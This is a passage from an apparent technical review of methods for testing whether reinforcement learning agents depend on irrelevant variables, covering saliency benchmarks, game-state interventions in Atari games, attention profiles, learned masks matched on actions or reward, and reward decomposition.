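SARFA was best for the advantage and black squares were best for the Q-value. This fits the formulas, since SARFA removes effects common to all actions. Huber and colleagues also report that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the game's score, while maps from the other methods regularly did.

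The results depended heavily on how the test hid the image. When the test used random noise instead of black pixels, a random map beat every method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. With a different kind of perturbation, SARFA and the square-covering method did better in the noise test but little better than a random map in the black-pixel test. A ranking of these methods may therefore reflect how closely each method's perturbation resembles the test's.

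In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) included a commercial basketball game with 520 observation variables, which shows how well the methods work on a long list of separate variables, as Atari images can't. They also included smaller games such as Lunar Lander, which has 8. They set variables to zero in order of importance and recorded how often the policy still chose the same action, averaged over different numbers of masked variables. This figure should be low when important variables are masked, because the action should change, and high when unimportant ones are.

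| Method | Basketball, important masked | Basketball, unimportant masked | Lunar Lander, important masked | Lunar Lander, unimportant masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularSHAP | 0.214 | 0.894 | 0.116 | 0.693 |
| LIME | 0.215 | 0.779 | 0.323 | 0.472 |
| SARFA | 0.361 | 0.709 | 0.388 | 0.363 |
| Blur-type perturbation | 0.364 | 0.687 | 0.382 | 0.353 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.323 | 0.522 | 0.203 | 0.618 |
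| DeepSHAP | 0.337 | 0.493 | 0.188 | 0.663 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing scores back through the network. Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods generally perform better than perturbation methods, and in Lunar Lander they clearly did. In the basketball game, however, SARFA and the blur-type method were much better at identifying variables the policy did not need. This is only one game, but it is the only one in the benchmark with many variables.

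TabularSHAP, the researchers' own method, did best on both measures in both games. It trains a group of decision trees to imitate the policy and computes Shapley values for the trees, so its scores describe the policy only as well as the trees imitate it. It was fast, taking 0.003 seconds per explanation in the basketball game, compared with about 10 seconds for LIME. Setting variables to zero may favour some methods, because it has no effect on a variable that is already zero. In a different test, which made small random changes to the variables, LIME did best in the basketball game and TabularSHAP was less impressive.

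*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists another test of faithfulness, which checks whether the scores add up to the change in the network's output. For the policy with a duplicate variable, scores of 0.25 and 0.25 pass, and so do scores of 0.5 and 0, so this test can't show whether the network uses z.

A newer benchmark in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps predict what the policy will do next. It covers three policies for the open-world survival game Crafter, one trained to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation and predicts the policy's action in an unseen situation. The researchers treat Shapley-based scores as useful but possibly noisy evidence, and they verify explanations only with tools that alter the situation and rerun the policy.

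## How can one test whether a highlighted variable drives the policy?

A saliency map can suggest which variables a policy uses, but confirming this requires an intervention, such as moving the highlighted object and checking whether the agent behaves differently.

### Changing the pixels or changing the game

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* explains why a saliency map made by altering the observation and rerunning the network is a weak test of whether a variable drives the policy. In a video game, the underlying state determines the image, and the network computes its action from the image. A method that blurs the ball alters the image after the game has drawn it, producing a picture the game could never have drawn. The network's output for that picture may be little evidence of how it normally plays.

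A researcher can instead move the ball in the game's state and let the game render the new image. The researcher can also use this method to test claims about things that have no fixed set of pixels, such as "the agent aims at gaps in the bricks", since gaps can appear in different places on the screen.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of intervention. A distortion, such as blurring, changes pixels but not the game state. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state but keeps the concept under test intact, as when mirroring the screen moves a gap in the bricks without removing it. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes something else that matters. For example, moving the ball in Pong changes both its height and its distance from the agent's paddle, so a change in behaviour would not show which of these the policy uses.

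### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

The same researchers looked at 90 papers that cited one of four types of saliency map, and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. These papers treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and proposed a reason for its behaviour in 40. They gave further experimental evidence for only three.

For one of the three, the evidence was data from further runs of the game. For the other two, Annasamy and Sycara changed the game. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the route. The agent ignored the pellet and made its usual moves. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

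Two of the untested claims are that the Pong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* paid attention to very little besides its own paddle and that it exploited the game's deterministic nature. Others would be hard to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

To make such claims testable, the researchers recommend a template:

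{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

In the Pong shortcut, the opponent's paddle may be salient because the agent has learned to estimate the ball's height from it. If so, the agent should follow the paddle when the paddle and ball are at different heights. One can test this by placing them at different heights and watching how the agent moves.

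### A tunnel, a score and five enemies

The researchers then tested three claims of their own, using agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method. They ran the games in ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that allows direct changes to the game state.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Deep agents are commonly said to learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball into it. The maps seemed to support this, because they highlighted the tunnel strongly once it had formed. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's position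 as well as on its being a tunnel.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route, much as the Sonic agents seem to have used the timer. They tried four changes: resetting the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at similar intervals, fixing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

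All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early. The displayed number should have no effect on the enemies or the passages, so this is good evidence that the policy responded to an irrelevant variable. The map correctly highlighted the score. But the score's saliency changed over time in nearly the same way whether the agent played well or badly. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps, −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps, and 0.15 to 0.29 for gradient maps. The maps therefore gave little indication of how much each change would reduce the reward.

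The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to watch for nearby enemies. The researchers had formed this impression by watching the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between saliency and distance for the five enemies. The blur maps showed a modest one, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the blur maps' correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so distance probably had not caused the pattern.

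In the Breakout and enemy experiments, the researchers measured saliency after each change but not whether the agent aimed at the tunnel or avoided the enemy, so the agent might still do either. The results show that the saliency maps were poor evidence of these behaviours, which supports the paper's conclusion that such maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour by themselves.

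### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle from their Pong agents and measured the effect on behaviour directly. The agents' importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, but the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

The researchers recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. They also note that the ball flickers on screen, which could make the paddle the more reliable guide.

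A screen without an opponent is unfamiliar to the agents. A second change largely avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but holding it still after it returns the ball, while the ball travels towards the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for this version, on Pong's scale from −21 to 21. A deep Q-network dropped from 19 to −15, and a PPO agent from 18 to −15. This change did not make the game harder, since the opponent was no better at returning shots. Most likely, the agents had been using the opponent's movement to judge where the ball was.

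An agent trained with IMPALA, a distributed actor-critic method, dropped only from 9 to 6. It played worse to begin with, but it evidently relied much less on the shortcut.

The maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, but a policy can use a highlighted object in several ways, and viewers tend to assume the sensible one. The opponent's paddle affects whether a shot scores, so it is not strictly reward-independent. Delfosse and colleagues estimate that an agent has to hit the ball with the outer three pixels of its paddle to produce a steep shot, and that the opponent still returns about 22% of these. A policy could therefore sensibly use the opponent's position to choose its shots. It takes a shortcut only if it uses that position in place of the ball's. Agents that never receive the opponent's position can also play well, so using it to choose shots seems to help little.

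### Simplified games and human players

The Pong variation belongs to HackAtari, which Blüml and colleagues built to test agents on more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so the researchers edit the console's memory while a game runs. To freeze the opponent in Pong, for example, they check the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, they overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

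Most of the variations are meant to make a game easier, or at least no harder. Some change only colours. Others stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the monkeys and coconuts that threaten the player in Kangaroo.

The researchers tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, without any further training. They measured the change in performance as

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

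where M is the agent's score in the original game, R is the score of an agent that acts at random, and M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the variation. A value of −100% means that the agent is no better than random in the altered game.

To check that the variations were not harder, they recruited 128 people online (another passage of the paper gives 134) for 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. People's scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, and much higher in 11. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze.

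The agents' scores mostly fell. IMPALA did best of the standard deep agents, but even its performance dropped by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. These are some of the average scores before and after a change:

| Game and change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
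| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels coped better with colour changes, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed. The agents designed by Delfosse and colleagues, which choose actions with a decision tree, had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%.

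### What a drop in score can mean

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts. However, an agent may have learned to use the right variables and still adapt poorly to anything new. The researchers raise this objection against earlier tests, which used harder versions of games. They reply that people do as well or better on the simplified versions used in their own tests, so difficulty can't explain the agents' failures.

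This rules out the explanation that the variation is harder to play, but the agent may still fail because the variation is unfamiliar. Making the paddle and ball red in Breakout reduced the PPO agent's score from 391 to 4. Any good Breakout player has to use the ball and the paddle, so the agent was probably using the right objects and could no longer recognise them. Depending on colour is a different fault from following the wrong object, although it can also be called a shortcut. The human comparison is also uneven, because people could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' weights were fixed.

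In Kangaroo, the change may have removed the agents' source of points. The goal is to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more points and that agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch them. Without monkeys, such an agent scores nothing. It does fail to pursue the intended goal, but this failure doesn't involve an irrelevant variable. Subtracting the random agent's score does not correct for the lost points.

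A drop in performance is most informative when the researcher is testing a particular variable and can compare the drop with the effect of a similar change to something else. Freezing the opponent in Pong comes close to this, because it breaks one known correlation without changing how any object looks. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that HackAtari has no common scale of difficulty, which makes it hard to compare drops between variations.

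### From heatmaps to attention profiles

Beylier and colleagues combine saliency maps with this kind of controlled comparison. They reduce many maps to one number per object, called an attention profile. "Attention" here means an object's share of the saliency, and has nothing to do with the network component of the same name. The calculation works as follows:

1. Collect 50 observations in which every object of interest is visible and no two overlap, and label which pixels belong to which object.
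2. For each observation, use relevance propagation to score the units in the network's last hidden layer by their contribution to the output. Keep the highest-scoring units that together account for at least 90% of the total.
3. Trace the relevance of each of these units back to the pixels, and add up the pixel scores within each object.
4. Weight these sums by the units' own scores, add them together, and average over the 50 observations.

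In symbols, the attention to object j is

h(j) = (1/|X|) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) R_j^{(k)}(x)

where X is the set of observations, R_k(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output, and R_j^{(k)}(x) is the part of that unit's relevance that comes from object j. As a made-up example, suppose two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball accounts for 0.5 of the first and 0.25 of the second. The attention to the ball is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

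Because the 50 observations stay the same throughout training, any change in the profile comes from changes in the network's weights. This helps separate what the network has learned from a saliency method's general tendency to highlight edges or bright objects. The researchers state that a profile alone cannot establish that the policy uses an object, so they pair profiles with tests of behaviour.

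### A ball that earns nothing

One of these tests used three versions of Pong. The first had one ball. The second had an extra ball that bounced like the first but never affected the score. In the third, the agent also gained a point for hitting the extra ball and lost one for missing it.

The unrewarded ball is a distractor because it affects neither the reward nor the movement of the rewarded ball. Agents trained with it attended most to the rewarded ball, but they still attended somewhat to the distractor at the end of training. When both balls earned points, the agents attended more to the extra ball. The profiles of 50 agents from each of the two-ball versions were almost completely distinct.

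The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents usually went for the ball that had received more attention. Those trained with the distractor still sometimes went after it, although it had never given them a reward. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers swapped the balls' colours in training, so brightness did not explain it.

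The distractor ball may have been informative early in each rally. Both balls start in the middle at the same speed, moving in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions. Until a paddle hits one of them, an agent can infer the height of one ball from the height of the other. This could explain why an agent learned to respond to the distractor, but not why it chased the distractor.

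During training, attention in all three versions moved from the displayed scores to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to the agent's own paddle. The last shift coincided with better play.

### Recoloured bricks

Beylier and colleagues also trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout and three other Atari games. The algorithms were A2C, PPO, the standard deep Q-network and QR-DQN, a Q-network variant that predicts a range of possible returns. In all four games, the profiles differed clearly between algorithms, even among agents with similar scores.

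In Breakout, the two kinds of Q-network ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. The researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original

During training, Δr came close to −1 for the Q-networks, meaning they lost nearly all their reward, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and a wall, which together covered a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so a change of colour alone does not explain the Q-networks' loss of reward. The control makes this result better evidence of what the policies use than a drop in score alone.

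The researchers suspected that the difference came from the store of past experiences that Q-networks learn from, because it lets them learn many times from rare events, such as unusual brick patterns. They trained more agents with stores of between 100 and a million experiences. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small stores to about 60% with large ones, and standard Q-networks with small stores performed better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. In the mazes that Suau and colleagues studied, however, a larger store made Q-networks more robust, so its effect seems to depend on the task.

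Blüml and colleagues got a different result when they made all the bricks red. Their standard Q-network did slightly better, although the score of a newer variant, i-DQN, dropped from 259 to 103. The agents came from different training runs, and the new colours may have differed in brightness, which these networks can detect even though they usually receive greyscale images. A result from one recolouring may therefore not apply to another colour or another set of agents.

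### Fixed and moving buttons

The third set of experiments used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm has to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour shown on a screen. The agent receives an image and proprioception (signals about its own joints and muscles). It attended more to proprioception than to the image.

The buttons were always in the same places, so the agent could learn where to reach without looking at them and lose no reward. To test whether the fixed positions explained the agents' attention, Beylier and colleagues trained ten new agents while randomly shifting the buttons by 10 centimetres. These agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons.

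They also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the task, but it means the comparison is between agents that had mastered their task and agents that had not. A more direct test would move the buttons for the original agents and check whether they reached for the old positions.

In another task, the arm used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Attention to proprioception increased while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and attention to the image increased later, when the reward depended on steering the car into its space. The profile therefore changed along with the information the agent needed.

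### Limits of the profiles

An attention profile can include only objects that someone has defined in advance, so an irrelevant variable that nobody labelled would not appear. The labels come from the games' memory, colours or the simulator. Beylier and colleagues note that the choice of objects can bias the result, and that relations such as distance and speed are difficult to label.

The background is the most important case to test. In the custom Pong games, the researchers compared how much saliency four methods assigned to the objects and to the background. Gradients, smoothed gradients, and blurring each assigned more than 60% to the background. Relevance propagation assigned the most to the objects, which the researchers regard as support for choosing it. But if the networks do respond to the background, a method that highlights it less is less faithful. Finding out whether they do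 requires a test that changes the background.

For the games, they also used a version of relevance propagation that counts only positive contributions, so it can assign relevance to a variable the policy ignores. They reproduced their main findings with the other three methods, including the differences between algorithms and between versions of Pong. A2C and PPO agents also use the same last hidden layer for the actor and the critic, so some of the attention may reflect information the critic uses.

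### Searching for harmful shortcuts

In the experiments so far, a person chose which variable to change. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) automates part of this search. It looks for causal confusion, in which an agent relies on a correlation that does not hold everywhere. In the paper's example, a medical system learns to associate arm pain with heart attacks and then recommends emergency care for a minor arm injury. Arm pain is misleading when judging a possible heart attack but relevant when treating an injured arm, so the right set of variables can differ from state to state.

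Their method has four steps:

1. Find critical states, defined as those with a higher value V than any state the agent can reach in one move. These tend to come just before a large reward.
2. Train a single network to act as many policies, each of which sees only some of the variables. In each episode, the algorithm picks a subset at random, sets the other variables to zero, and tells the network which subset it is using.
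3. In each critical state, set one variable to a new value. Keep the altered state only if it is novel, with novelty defined as 1/√n for a state the agent has visited n times, and as 1 for a state it has never visited. The threshold of 0.9 admits only states visited at most once.
4. Run the original policy and the subset policies from the altered state for a few steps. Flag the state if the original does much worse than one of the others.

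The last step addresses the objection that the original policy may have failed because the change made the task impossible. If a policy that cannot see some variable succeeds where the original fails, the task is still possible, and the original's use of that variable is a likely cause of its failure.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a taxi game with an added variable that describes the passenger and normally indicates the destination. They deliberately confused the policy by randomising the destination during training, so that only the description was useful. The method found 16 critical states and tried about nine changes in each. It flagged four states, one for each possible destination, in which the taxi was about to drop the passenger off. A policy without access to the description did much better in those states. The method flagged no pick-up states, which fits Jong and Stone's results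 for their taxi game.

In a traffic game, the confused policy ignored the traffic light and copied the car in front. The method flagged the situation in which that car drives through a red light. A policy without access to the other car's action stopped correctly there, but it would be unsafe in other situations, where the agent needs that information to avoid collisions. After the researchers retrained both agents to use the recommended variables in the flagged situations, the method no longer flagged anything.

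Both tests used shortcuts that the researchers had planted, so they don't show how often the method would find unknown ones. The method would also be hard to use with many variables. The taxi game's five variables already give 32 subsets, and the researchers chose four of these by hand. They also examined the flagged states by hand to work out where the shortcut caused harm. The definition of a critical state could miss dangerous moments, such as a near-collision in which one move leads to safety, because the safe state that follows is usually at least as valuable as the one before it. And because the method compares returns, it won't flag a policy that responds to an irrelevant variable without losing reward.

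### When two variables carry the same information

If a researcher changes one variable while holding the others fixed and the action probabilities change, the policy responds to that variable in that observation, even if the variable is strongly correlated with others in ordinary play. For example, if the policy is αx + (1 − α)z and x and z are always equal in training, raising z by 1 while holding x fixed changes the output by 1 − α.

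If nothing changes, the conclusion is much weaker. Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are both above the agent's paddle, and the agent moves up. Three simple policies would all do this, but they respond differently when a researcher lowers one or both objects:

| The policy moves up if | Lower the ball only | Lower the opponent only | Lower both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the ball is above | Stops moving up | Still moves up | Stops moving up |
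| either object is above | Still moves up | Still moves up | Stops moving up |
| both objects are above | Stops moving up | Stops moving up | Stops moving up |

A researcher who changed one object at a time would conclude that the second policy uses neither object. Lowering only the ball would not distinguish the first policy from the third.

With two variables that can each take two values, four screens cover every combination and identify the rule. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Even testing only pairs would take 509,545 tests or more for an observation with 1,010 variables, and changing any one pair would not affect a policy that follows the majority of five identical sensors. Grouping variables that always moved together in training and changing each group as a whole can reduce the work.

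Changing variables as a group can also fail to reveal that the policy uses them. A policy that responds to the distance between the ball and its own paddle won't react if both move up by the same amount, although it uses both positions. Testing a group therefore also requires changing its members separately.

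## Can a learned mask or the reward signal identify the variables that matter?

Testing every combination of variables by hand soon becomes impossible, so some researchers train a second network to find the ones the policy uses. For each observation, this network outputs a mask that hides as many pixels as possible while leaving the policy's behaviour unchanged. The policy presumably did not need the hidden pixels.

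The answer depends on whether the policy's action or its reward has to stay the same. Most of these methods require the same action (action matching), while a few require only the same reward (reward matching). The two criteria can give different results for exactly the variables that do not affect reward.

### Hiding as much as possible

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, call their mask network SSINet. They start with a finished policy π and run it to collect 50,000 observations, along with the actions it chose. They then train the mask network f to minimise

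L = Σ ½ ‖π(f(s) ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α ‖f(s)‖₁

where s is an observation, f(s) ⊙ s is the masked observation, and ‖f(s)‖₁ is the sum of the mask's weights. The first term penalises any change in the policy's output. The second is a sparsity term, which penalises every pixel left visible, and α sets how heavily. The policy itself does not change.

The made-up Pong policy used earlier to compare attribution methods shows what the two terms do. Its logit for moving up is u = 2x + 0.1w + 0z, where x is the height of the ball and w and z are background pixels, all currently equal to 1. The mask has to minimise

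½ (2m_x + 0.1m_w − 2.1)² + α (m_x + m_w + m_z)

Any α above zero removes z, which the policy ignores. Once α reaches 0.01, the best mask removes w too, even though the policy responds to it. The ball stays fully visible until α reaches 0.2. The sparsity term can therefore make a mask look clean by hiding weak responses, but not if their combined effect is large enough. With 100 pixels like w, hiding them all would change the logit by 10, and at α = 0.04 the best mask would keep 96% of their total weight.

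Shi and colleagues tested SSINet's masks on Atari games by training new policies on only the unmasked pixels. In the racing game Enduro, the average return was 2,755 with SSINet's masks, 1,741 with masks from the blur method and 820 with masks from gradients. SSINet's masks therefore keep enough information to play well, but the original policy may have used different information, since the new policies learned from the masked images.

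They also used Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the policy sees a camera image and sets the car's speed and steering. They trained the policy on one map and tested it on ten, with and without the mask. On nine of the ten maps, the average return was higher with the mask, which the researchers take as evidence that the mask filters out irrelevant information. But the return would not have changed if the mask had left the policy's actions unchanged. Unless the differences are due to chance, the unmasked policy was responding to something the mask hid.

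The masks also suggested why the car sometimes failed on new maps. At one sharp corner, unlike anything on the training map, the highlighting moved from the white edge line to the surrounding grass and water, and the car got stuck. The mask network had probably not seen such corners either, so its own error may explain some of this shift.

To compare the masks numerically, the researchers labelled the right edge line and the dashed centre line as the relevant features. Masks for agents trained with SAC and TD3 kept nearly all of these lines but also a lot of background. Masks for a PPO agent hid most of the background, and that agent drove better on every map. But the labels reflect what people expect a driver to use, and later experiments cast doubt on whether the centre line is relevant.

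### What to put in place of a hidden pixel

SSINet hides pixels by turning them black. In the game Tennis, a relevant object is already black, so hiding it changed nothing. The researchers had to add a small value to every pixel before applying the mask.

VisionMask, which Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, fills hidden areas with a chosen reference image instead. It outputs a separate mask for each possible action and tests the mask for the chosen action in two ways:

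1. Keep the highlighted pixels and fill in the rest. The policy should still choose the same action.
2. Fill in the highlighted pixels and keep the rest. The policy should now have no preference among the actions.

Other terms in the training objective keep the masks small and smooth. The second test helps with redundant variables, as with the earlier Pong agent that moves up if either the ball or the opponent's paddle is above it. When both are above it, SSINet can reproduce the action by keeping just one, and its sparsity term encourages this. VisionMask has to highlight both, because either one left among the remaining pixels would still make the agent move up. But a policy may favor some action even on an empty screen. A Mario agent might run right by default, for example, and then no mask could fully pass the second test.

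Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with LIME, SARFA, the blur method and RISE, which hides random parts of the image. They report that VisionMask's F1 score for reproducing the policy's actions was 30.08% higher on average. In a test like Huber and colleagues', which uncovers pixels in order of importance, VisionMask did 14.9% better. Its F1 advantage over RISE varied between games, with 0.70 against 0.30 in Super Mario Bros. but only 0.51 against 0.47 in Enduro. The comparison favours VisionMask because it is trained to reproduce the policy's action from a masked image.

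Once trained, VisionMask produced masks for 970 Mario images in 10 seconds, while RISE took about 52 minutes and LIME almost 26 hours.

The researchers checked some masks by painting the highlighted objects out of the image. Mario moved left when there were piranha plants ahead and jumped right when they were removed. In another scene, removing a highlighted brick wall changed Mario's action, but removing the unhighlighted ground behind him did not, which makes the ground a useful control. Because these edits change only the image, they are weaker evidence than moving an object in the game's state.

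The choice of reference image strongly affects how the mask treats irrelevant variables. Zuo and colleagues did not get clear masks with black or blurred images, but got better ones with images that resembled each game's background, such as an empty sea for the submarine game Seaquest. Replacing the background with a matching image leaves the observation unchanged, so the mask will hide the background even if the policy depends on its colour. Choosing such an image in effect assumes that the background does not matter.

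### An objection to matching actions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that matching an agent's actions explains its neural network, not the agent. An agent learns to collect reward, and its actions are only a means to that.

In Yang and colleagues' first example, a car has to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Steering left by 0.12 and by 0.15 both avoid it and earn the same reward. A mask that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly may keep details that affect only the precise angle. They describe this as a kind of overfitting.

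In their second example, two agents see the same screen, with one ball to the left and another in the middle, and both move right. One is trying to catch the middle ball and the other to avoid the left one. Yang and colleagues say action matching would give the same explanation for both, because the actions are the same.

The second example is less convincing. If the first agent's network responds to the middle ball and the second agent's to the left ball, hiding the left ball will change only the second agent's action, and the two masks will differ. The masks must be the same only if both networks respond to the screen in the same way. In that case, the difference in purpose lies in the agents' tasks, and someone who wants to know what the network uses loses no information.

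### Learning a mask from reward

Matching reward is harder than matching actions. SSINet can use gradient descent because the policy is a neural network, so it is possible to calculate how a small change in the mask would change the action. The environment then turns the action into a reward, and it does not supply a gradient. Yang and colleagues get round this by treating the search for a mask as a reinforcement learning problem of its own, and call the method RL-in-RL. It works as follows:

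1. Show the finished policy an observation s and record the reward r for the action it chooses.
2. Have the mask network hide part of s, and give the result to the same policy, which may choose a different action.
3. Find the reward r̃ for that action in the same situation.
4. Give the mask network a reward of −(r − r̃)², which is highest when the two rewards are equal, and subtract α times the sum of the mask's weights.
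5. Restart the environment and repeat, using PPO to improve the mask network.

The environment restarts after every step because a slightly different action leads to a different next image, and comparing rewards from different situations would be misleading. The method therefore needs a simulator that can try two actions from the same starting point.

A mask learned by matching only the immediate reward can hide variables that matter. In the corridor example, every action in a given cell earns the same immediate reward, so a mask could hide the whole observation, including the robot's position, and still match that reward perfectly. Many games have a milder form of this problem. Yang and colleagues found a nonzero reward on only 1.36% of the steps in Pong, although they regard their results there as evidence that the method can work despite such sparse rewards.

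They also propose a version that compares the discounted rewards over K steps. The policy sees the masked observation only at the first step and the full observation afterwards. This resembles the Shapley values for performance, which are also computed by hiding variables in a single state. A mask can still hide a variable if the policy can make up for the resulting mistake within the K steps. With K = 10 in Duckietown, the masks highlighted the same lines as before but further down the road.

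On Atari, the masks from RL-in-RL were about as good as SSINet's. The average return on images masked by RL-in-RL was 2,802 in Enduro, slightly above SSINet's. It was 2,561 in Seaquest, compared with 2,357 for SSINet, and 738 in Space Invaders, compared with 740.

### The yellow line

The two methods differed more clearly in Duckietown. SSINet highlighted the left and right white lines and the yellow centre line. RL-in-RL usually highlighted only the right white line and switched to the left one when no other line was in view. The road and the car have fixed widths, so the right line alone is enough to work out where the others are.

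Yang and colleagues tested the difference by removing one line at a time from the simulated road and averaging the policy's return over 100 random seeds. Removing the yellow line had little effect, removing the left line reduced the return slightly, and removing the right line reduced it sharply. They conclude that action matching highlights a redundant feature.

They then changed RL-in-RL's reward to one for matching actions, and the yellow line reappeared in the masks. This rules out the training method as the cause. In another test, they compared the policy's actions on masked and unmasked images. The actions matched less closely on a road without the yellow line, and more closely when they added two extra yellow lines. They infer that the line helps the policy locate the car precisely enough to repeat the same action.

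These results support action matching as a way to explain what the network does. If the yellow line helps to reproduce the policy's exact steering, the steering probably depends on the line. The researchers showed that the return does not depend on the line by removing it, but they did not report whether the steering changed.

Action matching may have been correct in another test, where it highlighted a yellow line for a policy that Yang and colleagues had trained on roads without one. They say the line obviously has nothing to do with this policy's decisions, but the policy was never trained to ignore it. Song and colleagues' calculations show that leftover initial weights can make a policy respond to inputs that did not vary in training.

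### Which question each mask answers

Yang and colleagues accept that features found by matching actions help people predict what an agent will do. They liken the features found by matching reward to a "safety boundary", meaning what the agent must see to perform as expected.

Ideal masks of the two kinds would treat irrelevant variables as follows, if reward matching covers enough steps:

| What the policy does | Matching actions | Matching reward |
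| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the lamp in the corridor | Hides the lamp | Hides the lamp |
| In cell 3, goes left under a green lamp and right under a red one | Keeps the lamp | Hides the lamp |
| Uses the timer to decide when Sonic should jump | Keeps the timer | Keeps the timer |

The second row is the main reason not to rely on reward matching alone. The policy responds to an irrelevant variable, but a mask that matches reward hides this because the response does not lower reward in the situations tested, though it may in others. The third row shows that reward matching can also select variables that do not affect reward. The timer has no effect on reward, but an agent that depends on it would play badly without it.

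A mask meant to show whether a policy responds to irrelevant variables should be trained to match the policy's actions, with α low enough to keep weak responses. A mask trained to match reward shows which information the policy needs to maintain its reward. A variable that appears only in the action-matching mask is a good candidate for an intervention.

### Dividing the reward into parts

A reward that comes from several sources can also help explain a policy. In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher and filling in its holes. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the agent a reward of 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole.

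An older technique called reward decomposition learns a separate action-value function Q_i for each source of reward. The agent takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action a to action b, one compares them source by source:

Δ_i = Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, b)

In one situation, the agent moved left when it could have moved left and struck at the same time. The values were:

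| Source of reward | Move left | Move left and strike | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitting the gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | 0.396 |
| Filling holes | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Total | 1.565 | 1.216 | 0.349 |

The agent therefore moved left because it expected more reward from the gopher, although it expected slightly less from holes. The comparison does not show which parts of the screen led to these estimates. When Lu and colleagues made saliency maps for the separate values, the map for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. They call this a mistake that puts the effect before the cause. The map could also be accurate, if the value function uses the score to predict reward.

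### One mask for each source of reward

Causal state distillation adds a mask for each source of reward. The aim is to divide the information in the observation into parts that each explain one source, leaving a remainder that affects neither the reward nor the action. If ψ(s) stands for the features that a network extracts from the observation, the part for source i is

c_i = m_i(s) ⊙ ψ(s)

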